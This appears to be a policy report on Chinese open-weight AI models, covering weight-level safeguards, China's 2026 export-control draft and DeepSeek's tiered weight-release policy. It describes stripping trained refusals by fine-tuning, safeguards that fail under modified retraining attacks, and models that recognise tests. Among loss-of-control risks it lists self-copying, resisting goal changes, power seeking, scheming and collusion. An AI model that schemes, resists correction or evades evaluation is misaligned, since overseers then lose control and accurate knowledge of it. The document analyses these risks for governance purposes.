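CAISI treats its results on GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easy misuse would be, because users can also remove the refusals trained into the weights. Researchers have therefore looked for lasting protection, either by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or by making the weights hard to retrain.

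For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats but equally well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training.

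This is the most promising result so far, because a model can't output information it never learned. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt or connected the model to a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, with about 1/400 as many weights as Kimi K3, and a model that reasons well might work out some of what its developer had removed. Filtering is also likely to be less useful against cyberattacks, because writing attack code uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

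Attempts to make models resist retraining have a weaker record. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper by Qi, Wei and colleagues, examined two such methods that had looked durable in their developers' own tests. The protection failed when the researchers made small changes to the tests. A developer whose safeguards hold against a few attacks may therefore have learned little about how they will hold against the next one, and anyone with a copy of the weights can keep trying in private for years.

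The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tools that can help researchers identify models and trace their spread after release, though developers apply these tools inconsistently. The tools could help investigators after an attack but would not prevent one.

UK AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. That seems right for biology, where filtering training data, refusing requests and checking sales of materials each add an obstacle. It is unclear how much dangerous biology Chinese developers filter from their training data. V4 Pro 0813's high biology scores suggest that DeepSeek left a good deal in, although a developer could remove the most dangerous material and the model could still do well on general biology tests.

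### What a finding of "not yet" is worth

None of these testers reported that a released Chinese model adds a risk of catastrophe, but most of them tested how a model compared with others, not whether it adds such a risk. A model six months behind the leaders is still dangerous if the leaders became dangerous seven months ago. There are signs that the lack of such findings may not last. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform covers frontier models generally, and its indices are based on tests, not actual harm.

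The tests probably understate what a determined attacker could get out of these models. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. Concordia and Fangcun tested the models through an API, so they could not alter the weights. OpenAI went further with the open-weight models it released in August 2025 by retraining a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then testing that copy. Testers would need to do the same with Chinese models to learn the most harm a release could enable.

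In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. The committee wants Americans to use fewer Chinese models, so it has a reason to emphasise hidden dangers. But the warning has some support, because the Chinese testers have their own doubts about models that recognise when they are being tested.

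Tests can also overstate the danger. Webster points out that Anthropic had a skilled security team and a great deal of computing power, as well as a new model, when it used Mythos to find long-standing flaws in widely used software. A criminal group with an equally good open model might achieve much less. Webster also reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter extraordinary dangers first. If they are right, the gap between American and Chinese models gives everyone a few months' warning.

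Developers have not always reported testing their models before release. DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2, published in late 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The company may have run some without publishing the results. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Transformer made a similar criticism of earlier releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and warned that the dangers of open models might become clear only after a major misuse. DeepSeek has since adopted a policy that requires separate approvals for publishing a model's weights and for offering it as a hosted service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

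Outside testers can't fill the gap unless developers give them time before release. The joint test of Kimi K3 was early enough to inform a decision about whether to release the weights, but it covered only cyber skills. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covered more, but it came out on 8 July, three weeks too late to affect the release.

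## Legal powers over weight releases and the 2026 export rules

A bad test result can stop a release only if someone with authority over the developer acts on it before the weights are published. Until October 2026, Chinese officials seem to have had no rule written for stopping a release, though they could have told a company not to publish and it would probably have obeyed. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring companies to register before exporting certain AI technologies, and proposed requiring an export licence for the largest models.

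### What domestic law requires

The main domestic rules are the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Companies had filed 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them in that year, according to China Policy. They had also registered 435 applications through a lighter procedure for products that run on an already filed model. Each app must display its model's name and filing number.

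The measures cover services offered to the public in China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public, so a firm that only uploaded weights to Hugging Face could reasonably argue that it had nothing to file. Few firms are in that position, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all run chatbots. Even for those firms, the CAC's approval is for the service. If the CAC rejected a chatbot, the developer could not launch it in China, but the measures would not forbid publishing the same model's weights. A sensible developer would still take the refusal as a warning.

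This gap follows from the measures' purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of the draft measures and of two earlier rules, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. To control information, officials only need to check whoever offers a model to Chinese users. A start-up that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights has to file it with the CAC, which can then examine its answers. This check doesn't work for a model that could help someone attack a power company, because the attacker would run it privately without filing it.

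The CAC has more direct power over the sites that host models. Its recurring Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns began as clean-ups of online content and now extend to open-source communities. Hosts face penalties if they fail to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic datasets and models. The CAC could use this power to have a model removed from ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site. But ModelScope holds around 170,000 models and Hugging Face more than 2 million, and people will usually have copied a model before anyone finds a problem with it.

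National standards have added little so far. One, in force since March 2025, makes open-source licences easier to compare, and three from the central bank deal with open-source software in finance. A draft standard for platforms that host models could matter more, though standards of this kind are voluntary. Alibaba Cloud is among the drafters, and its parent company runs a site that the standard would cover.

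A national AI law could settle who is responsible for published weights. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Academics have written their own versions, including a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A 2024 version would have reduced or removed the liability of people who publish AI as free open source if they had taken suitable safety measures.

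Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute, who wants lighter duties for open models, argues that risks can still be kept in check because open developers police themselves and everyone in the supply chain can share responsibility. This is sensible for ordinary harms. A hospital that adapts a model, for example, knows how its doctors use it, while the developer does not. But the hospital can't prevent a catastrophic misuse by someone else, and the developer's decision to publish may be the last chance to do so. In that case, developers would need to face strict duties before release if their duties afterward are light.

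### Why export controls came up in 2026

The discussion changed after Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chinese authorities were deeply worried about this ability and about the possibility that Washington might use it against Chinese interests, according to two of the people Reuters interviewed for The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). State media voiced similar concerns. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity firm 360, said China needed its own Mythos. He sells security products to the government, so he would gain from such a project.

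These fears were about an American model, and Zhou's remedy was to build a Chinese one. Officials may well have also worried that a Chinese equivalent of Mythos with public weights could be used against anyone, including Chinese banks and ministries, but the reports of their alarm don't mention this.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, which was possible only because it had kept the weights. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

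RANE judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, was almost as proficient as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. This probably overstates its ability, since the American and British institutes found GLM-5.2 several months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Officials could still conclude that a later Chinese model would soon equal Mythos.

In May, legal experts at the roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court had proposed three levels of control over open-source AI, according to a summary in one of the court's official journals cited by The Straits Times. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to make a simple filing. More advanced technologies would go through a security review. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would either not release them publicly or restrict them to use within China.

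Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stresses that this proposal was unofficial. The proposal still shows that people could recommend a ban on some releases in an official journal a few months after the premier had promised to support open source. The domestic-use option would be hard to apply to weights, because if thousands of Chinese companies had the files, any one of them could leak a copy. A hosted service that accepted only Chinese customers would be easier to control.

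MOFCOM held its own meetings with companies in June and early July. Reuters named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as participants. Officials from the NDRC, the planning agency, also attended. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including models not yet released. One person said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two people said the scope was undecided and the limits might apply only to future models. By 22 July the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times.

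Most of this was about keeping valuable technology in China. It followed an April order that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and new rules in June on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. Stricter penalties for theft would not have affected a company that released its weights on purpose. Only the talks' discussion of limits on open models is relevant to catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported the reasons officials gave for it. Discussing the talks on the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer listed security risk and the competitiveness of Chinese models among the priorities Beijing was balancing.

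Xi encouraged open source at the World AI Conference on 17 July, during these consultations, so the officials drafting the controls had to leave room for it.

### The draft list of 16 October

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The 2023 edition lists national security, the public interest, public morals and human health among the grounds for a ban. China has also used the catalogue for economic and diplomatic ends. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in the sale. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China was confident it led the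 world in them.

In Announcement No. 48, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. An annex gives the details, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through it entry by entry. The ministry's spokesperson described other entries in a published interview, as did Yuyuantantian, the state broadcaster's account, in a commentary that ifeng carried on 23 October. The table combines these descriptions of the main AI entries.

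| Technology | Proposed treatment | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Defined by what the technology does |
| Large models trained on "core data" | Prohibited | Models of any size that the developer then offers as a service |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Agents above a set level of performance, built specially or mainly for these uses |
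| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Models of any size that the developer then offers as a service |
| The largest or most capable models | Restricted | At least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | Splitting a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once, using at least 200 tools |
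| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Defined by what the technology does |
| AI chip design | Restricted | Chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Large computing clusters | Restricted | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" is the legal category for data that matter most to national security and the economy, and "important data" is the level below it. "Parameters" means weights. The "top ten" are the ten best models on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, though the descriptions of the annex don't name the evaluations. Rankings vary between tests, so a developer near tenth place may not know whether the rule applies.

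The entry for the largest models has three alternative conditions, and meeting any one is enough. Size is easy to verify, because anyone with the file can count the weights. Training compute is harder for an outsider to check, since it depends on how long the developer trained the model. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × number of training tokens

R1 used about 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the compute limit. Its 671 billion total weights are a third of the size limit. The rule would probably still have covered R1 in January 2025, because users ranked it among the best models in the world.

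Of the models released in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion weights. Nearly all the models people download are much smaller. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is about 1/74 of the size limit, but it scored only six points below Qwen3.8-Max on the Intelligence Index. A developer could therefore publish much of a large model's ability in a small one without a licence, unless the small model also reached the top ten.

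The proposed controls would not cover large parts of the AI business. A company could still sell access to a restricted model abroad through an API, an app or a website, or install a lightweight version on a device. It would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, Reuters also reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If it installed the model on its own cloud abroad, it could qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry grants on filing, without case-by-case review. The spokesperson described the risk in that case as relatively controllable.

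The ministry's rules would exclude technology that is already public through open-sourcing or academic papers, so weights published before the rules take effect, including those of Kimi K3, would be exempt. Open-sourcing a listed technology for the first time would count as an export but qualify for an automatic licence. The spokesperson said approval would be more or less immediate. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported the same distinction between past and future releases.

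### Registration now, licences later

The licence requirement is still a proposal, but companies have had to register listed exports since the day of the announcement. This duty covers exports that had already begun and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM lists four situations in which a company must register: it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party, or the ministry tells it to register. The fourth lets officials require registration of transfers that the first three don't cover.

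The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then fills in a form with its own and the recipient's details, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. The form suits a factory selling a process to one buyer, but a developer that publishes weights has no single recipient or destination and may charge nothing.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministry had published no amended draft or final list when Token Runner checked its pages on 28 October, and none seems to have followed by early December. Such a wait would not be unusual, since the ministry took about six months to finalise the battery entries it proposed in January 2025. The final thresholds could differ from the draft. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who took part in the consultations told Yuyuantantian that the drafters had already adjusted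 some of the AI entries over several months to keep up with the industry. They said the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions and companies now wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

### Following one model through the rules

Suppose a Chinese developer plans to publish the weights of a model that ranks fifteenth in the world. The model has 3 trillion weights, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 33 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.3 × 10¹³, or 2 × 10²⁵, operations, which is a fifth of the compute limit. The model still falls under the restricted entry because it has more than 2 trillion weights.

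Under the interim rules, the developer has to register before releasing the model. A free licence that lets anyone in the world use the model licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, and MiniMax evidently read the rule this way when it registered an open release in October. Token Runner notes that registration is not a licence. The announcement sets no waiting period and describes no procedure for refusing a registration. An official worried about the model would learn of the release beforehand, perhaps by only a few days, and would have to stop it by other means, such as phoning the founder or getting an order from a more powerful body.

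Once the catalogue takes effect, the developer would apply for an automatic licence and normally receive it almost at once. In Chinese trade law, automatic licensing has traditionally been a way to monitor goods that companies are free to export, and officials have had to grant the licence to anyone who applied properly. The spokesperson did not make clear whether the same duty applies here. If it does, the ministry could not refuse a licence merely because the model seemed dangerous.

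The official could instead argue that the model belongs under a prohibited entry. If the developer had trained it on core data and offered it as a service, the prohibition would apply regardless of the model's size or openness. The official could also use the entry on malicious code against a model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos. The drafters may have had specialised hacking tools in mind, but read literally, the entry would ban almost every strong general model, because nearly all of them can write some malicious code. That vagueness would let officials single out one model. Liu Hongmei, one of the Dacheng lawyers, told Yuyuantantian that companies may not export prohibited technologies, so an automatic licence would presumably not help the developer.

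Officials could also revise the list to withdraw the automatic licence from models above some level of capability. The spokesperson promised that the ministries would adjust the list as technology develops. A revision that goes through public comment takes months, which would be too slow for a danger discovered in the week of the release but would suit one that officials foresaw, perhaps because an American model had shown similar abilities.

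The developer might publish without a licence. The authorities could then punish the company, and under the State Council regulation in force since September they might stop its founder from leaving the country. But the weights would already be public, so the law can only deter such a release. The deterrent is probably strong for a large company with staff and investors in China.

### Permission by default

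The draft favours publishing a model's weights over exporting them privately. If the same developer wanted to install its model privately on the servers of a bank in Singapore, that would be a restricted export, and the developer would have to apply for an ordinary licence. If it published the weights for everyone, including the bank, it could expect an automatic licence. This suggests that limiting the spread of large models was probably not the officials' main aim.

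Other evidence suggests that the ministry wants releases to continue. The spokesperson named encouraging open source as one of two main considerations behind the AI entries, and said companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely. Yuyuantantian pointed out that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. The commentary also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, all within a week of the announcement. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed registration for some of its models, according to Token Runner.

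Yuyuantantian was trying to reassure the market, so its account of DeepSeek deserves some caution. MiniMax's statement is better evidence, because a listed company can be penalized for misleading investors. Both cases show that officials were not using the procedure to block ordinary releases in its first week. The cases are weaker evidence of how officials would treat a dangerous model. Neither the commentary nor Token Runner identifies the models or suggests that any official had doubts about them, and at this stage registration gave the ministry no formal power to refuse.

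Beijing's new powers support the opposite reading. Before October, a developer could publish a model without telling MOFCOM. Now the ministry gets advance notice, and soon it will probably have a licensing system for the largest models, with a list it can revise. The same state-media commentary that reassured companies said the system should let regulators identify and cut off transfers that could endanger national security, which it called "targeted interception" (定向拦截). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of models, though it was not doing so.

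Thorbecke's conclusion seems right, and it is compatible with the evidence that the rules favour openness. The ministry has set up a procedure that could restrict releases but has kept its conditions permissive. Once developers are used to registering and filing, officials could tighten those conditions for a few models without creating a new procedure or publicly abandoning open source. Gradient Flow had reached a similar view before the draft came out. It did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but no longer assumed that companies would publish every future model.

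If the ministry approves every open release for two years, though, refusing one can become harder. Developers and their customers will plan on approval, and the official who proposes the first refusal will have to explain the change to all of them. The American framework of January 2025, which Yuyuantantian contrasted with the Chinese draft, would have given officials even less power over open releases. It applied to the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

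### Keeping technology at home and preventing catastrophe

Chinese officials and commentators have given two kinds of reason for the October list, often together. One is that foreign rivals could profit from a model, and the other is that someone could use it to kill people.

Several of the entries, such as chip design, large clusters and solar cell production, look mainly like economic protection, because countries compete in these technologies. The duty to register when a foreign party takes control of a technology would apply to another deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), trade professor Cui Fan said the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests and keeps others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. The article's other experts also talked about preventing the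 outflow of core technology.

The spokesperson justified the cyber entries differently, saying that people could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. If non-state actors or malicious entities obtained such code, they could harm national security and "the common security of humanity" (人类共同安全). The stated purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. This is the nearest the Chinese government has come to saying, in connection with a binding rule, that it should withhold some AI technology because of what anyone might do with it. A similar entry in the biomedical part of the draft would prohibit exporting certain technologies involving disease-causing microbes, partly to protect human health worldwide.

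The thresholds for large models fit the economic aim better. One condition is a place in the world's top ten, which a model would lose if ten better ones came out, even though it could still do the same harm. The spokesperson also said that the ministries would promptly remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting an industry, but less sense for a model that could help someone produce a pathogen, unless equally good help is already available elsewhere and the model adds little risk. The size and compute conditions don't depend on competitors, but they are rough guides to danger, and a small model trained specially for biology could fall below both.

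Either aim should make officials more nervous about publication than about any other transfer, because an open release gives the technology to every foreign competitor and every criminal at once. Yet the ministry proposes to approve such releases almost automatically. The best explanation is that officials think the benefits of open models still outweigh both dangers. They probably also think current models are not dangerous enough to justify a refusal, which is what Webster inferred from earlier releases. If Beijing refused a licence to protect its companies' lead, it would go back on its offer to share AI with the world. It could defend a refusal on safety grounds much more easily, especially if it told other governments what it had found.

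A refusal on those grounds would first require somebody to find evidence for them. Yuyuantantian argued that this is easier than it sounds, because testing a model costs far less than training one, and government bodies and research institutes can afford it. That is true of many tests, and the joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 shows that outsiders can usefully test a model before its weights are public. However, the main items that MOFCOM asks for at registration do not include test results, and the announcement does not require an independent test. The ministry would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell it, or arrange its own test in the days before the release.

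## DeepSeek's own rules for releasing weights

If the Commerce Ministry has to rely on what developers tell it, the developers' own checks before a release matter a great deal. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on AI risk, which set out in writing for the first time when the company would not publish a model's weights.

The summary was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) by Guancha, a Shanghai news site. Guancha worked from copies that readers had saved, and other journalists had already described the text in detail. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have given a reason. It may have wanted to correct something, or somebody may have objected. The internal policy behind the summary may still be in force, but outsiders can't now be sure which rules the company follows, if any.

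### Four dangers, two approvals

DeepSeek calls the dangers it covers "systemic risks". IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reported that the policy concerns powerful abilities that people can use for good or harm. DeepSeek sorts the risks into four areas:

- cyberattack, meaning attacks on a large scale;
- chemical and biological risk, where a model makes it easier to design, obtain, spread or use a weapon;
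- harmful manipulation, where a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or a few who make important decisions;
- loss of control, which includes a model copying itself, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, or building and improving AI systems by itself.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, Zhao (2026) reported for Beijing News in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that shows that tendency.

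The available safeguards depend on how DeepSeek releases the model, so the company approves the hosted service and the weights separately. Before it publishes weights, it must test the model with the provider's guardrails switched off. Switching them off can change the result a lot, as it did in Concordia AI's shutdown test.

Testing without guardrails is probably the most useful rule in the policy, but it doesn't remove the refusals that DeepSeek has trained into the weights. OpenAI tested versions of its open-weight models that it had retrained to stop refusing, but none of the published accounts mentions DeepSeek doing this. The question about inclination has a similar weakness, because users can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning it. The answer still helps in assessing the risk of loss of control, because most people who run a model don't want it to resist them.

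DeepSeek wrote that it remains committed to open weights and doesn't regard openness itself as a risk. It argued that publishing weights speeds up research, lets outsiders check how a model behaves and allows users to keep their data on their own machines. ChinaTechNews reported that the company also considers the benefit to defenders, who can run a model locally and build safety tools with it.

### The three tiers

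DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed models available through an API. It does this separately for each risk area and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre overall could still be the world's most capable in one dangerous skill.

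The table combines the fullest Chinese account, by Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, with Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Also a red-line analysis, strict mitigation, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
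| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as intolerable. In a red-line analysis, its experts estimate how much risk would remain after all safeguards and how far that is from the line. At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private by default and releases them only if the analysis justifies an exception.

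At L2, DeepSeek gives priority to measures that still work after the weights are released, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, over those that don't, such as a filter on its own servers. The company promises only to consider a phased release, which could mean offering the hosted service for some months before releasing the weights, or giving the weights to selected researchers before everyone else.

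At every tier, DeepSeek won't go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It could then pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### A model with mixed ratings

Suppose a new DeepSeek model rates L1 in biology, L2 in cyberattack and L3 in manipulation, and also L1 in loss of control.

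DeepSeek could start with the hosted service, where it can block requests for propaganda, detect when one customer generates thousands of political messages, and close the account. If those measures reduce the risk enough, the company can launch the service and keep the weights private.

To publish the weights, DeepSeek would first have to test the model in all four areas without those measures. Biology and loss of control would then need only the standard assessment. For cyberattack, DeepSeek's experts would do a red-line analysis, in which they might consider whether a criminal gang could use the model to disable many hospitals at once. The company would also have to apply its mitigations strictly and consider releasing the model in phases.

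To release the weights, DeepSeek would need the experts to conclude that the published model would stay short of the red line for manipulation by a sufficient margin, and it would have to record how they reached that conclusion. If they couldn't conclude this, DeepSeek couldn't release the weights despite the good result in biology, because all of a model's abilities are in the same weights. It could retrain the model to be less persuasive and rate it again, or offer it only as a hosted service.

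If the experts found a margin, the ethics committee would still have to approve the release. DeepSeek would then publish the weights with a model card, a short document describing the model. The card has to name the risk areas assessed, summarise the results, including any outside tests, and explain the decision.

### When a rival's release lowers the tier

Call the new model's ability in one risk area *a*, the ability of the strongest open-weight model *o*, and that of the closed frontier *f*. The tiers are then

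L1: a < o

L2: o ≤ a < f

L3: a ≥ f

The harm someone could do with the model depends on *a*, but the model's tier also depends on *o* and *f*, which other companies can raise at any time.

The tests from the summer of 2026 show how easily this could happen. On ExploitBench, the test of writing attack code, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%. If DeepSeek had used only that test and its model had scored 28%, the model would have been L2 while GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model. It would have become L1 once Moonshot published Kimi K3, and DeepSeek could then have published it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

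This has a reasonable defence. If attackers can already download Kimi K3, DeepSeek adds little risk by releasing a weaker model. A company that ignored what rivals had published would lose the benefits of openness for little gain in safety.

But a weaker model can still add risk if it is much cheaper to run, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro was in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. A model with a lower average score may also be better at the step where an attacker is stuck. And if one developer releases a model it shouldn't have, every slightly weaker model becomes L1 under DeepSeek's rules, so DeepSeek's standard would depend partly on the least careful developer.

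Closed models have a similar effect at the top. If DeepSeek rated a model L3 and waited six months, OpenAI or Anthropic might well release something better, and the model would become L2. DeepSeek's models have trailed the best closed models by several months in most published comparisons. While that continues, L3 may rarely apply, even if DeepSeek's models become far more dangerous. If an open-weight model overtook the closed ones in some area, a model ranked between them would fit the definitions of both L1 and L3. It is unclear from the published accounts which would apply.

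The red lines partly compensate for this. A model that drops from L3 to L2 still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but the explicit ban on publishing without a recorded margin no longer applies. A model that drops from L2 to L1 needs only the standard assessment, though the general rule against releases with unacceptable risk still applies. Cheng reported that DeepSeek records both how much a release adds to existing risk and its cumulative contribution, which could reveal a danger that had built up over several small steps. At L1, however, DeepSeek would have to notice that danger without a red-line analysis, which is meant to find it.

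Rating models by comparison can also make the rules stricter than necessary. If every model were bad at manipulation, the best of them would still rate L3. The red-line analysis handles that case well, since a harmless model should pass it easily. The weakness is that comparison can make the rules too lenient, which DeepSeek could fix by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, regardless of what its rivals have published.

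### Who judges the margin

DeepSeek's experts decide how large a safety margin is sufficient, and ChinaTechNews reported that the company has set no fixed numerical limits. The American company xAI does use numbers, defining catastrophic misuse partly by expected deaths and economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI. Nobody can calculate the expected deaths from publishing a model with much precision, so xAI presumably needs expert judgment too, but outsiders can see its number and argue that it is too high.

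DeepSeek records the margin internally but hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models, so readers would have less information for disputing a decision to release one. A good summary in the model card would help, but readers couldn't check whether the experts had overlooked a way to misuse the model.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. All the regular members therefore work for the company, and some probably have targets that a delayed release would make harder to meet. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it sees a need. It also requires the team that evaluates models to be independent of the team that releases them, which should make it harder to change an inconvenient result before the committee sees it.

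Nobody outside DeepSeek can enforce these rules. The Commerce Ministry's planned licences would give it a separate power over releases, but it has not made them conditional on following such a policy. Liu doubted whether AI companies would keep voluntary promises when safety conflicted with business. For L3 models, though, safety and business may often both favour withholding the weights, because a model that matches the best closed ones is also the one DeepSeek could earn most from by keeping it private. If DeepSeek withheld such a model, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether it did so for safety or revenue.

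DeepSeek says that after a release it will follow public reports and research about the model and accept complaints. It also plans to re-evaluate models at major updates and adjust their training if safety gets worse. Retraining could improve only the hosted service and the next set of weights. The company also intends to forbid the harms in all four areas in its licence and terms of use, but R1's MIT License does not forbid them.

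### The framework behind the red lines

DeepSeek based its red-line analysis on version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written by Concordia AI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. (The Cyberspace Administration's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework is a separate document.) According to Guancha, the analysis covers five kinds of red line across the four risk areas and defines each risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the harm possible.

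In a cyberattack, the environment might be a power company with old software, the threat source might be a criminal gang, and the enabling ability might be writing attack code. With a hosted service, DeepSeek has some influence over the environment and the threat source, because it can turn customers away and limit which tools the model uses. Once it publishes the weights, it has to assume any environment and any user, so a red-line analysis for open weights depends mostly on what the model can do.

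The Shanghai laboratory had already applied version 1.0 to recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which it first published in July 2025 and was still updating in February 2026. The paper covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. DeepSeek's "loss of control" includes at least three of these.

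The laboratory also used "yellow lines", early warning indicators that mark a level of danger below the red lines. DeepSeek's tiers likewise determine which models need a closer look, but they reflect a model's rank among its rivals rather than its level of danger. DeepSeek made the red lines less protective than they could have been by putting the ranking first.

Concordia AI helped write the framework, and DeepSeek then paid it to test V4 Pro 0813, with results published on 25 November. The organisation is well qualified for both jobs. But if it misjudged where a red line should be, its tests might repeat the mistake, so it would be useful for somebody else to check a borderline L3 release.

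### What other Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, the Carnegie Endowment reported the following month. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for severe threats by attacking them as an adversary might. The wording resembled that of pledges leading developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year.

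Such promises don't specify when a company would withhold a model. Almost a year later, the Future of Life Institute found public safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek published its tiers about two years after signing the commitments. ChinaTechNews relayed a description of the result as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight releases.

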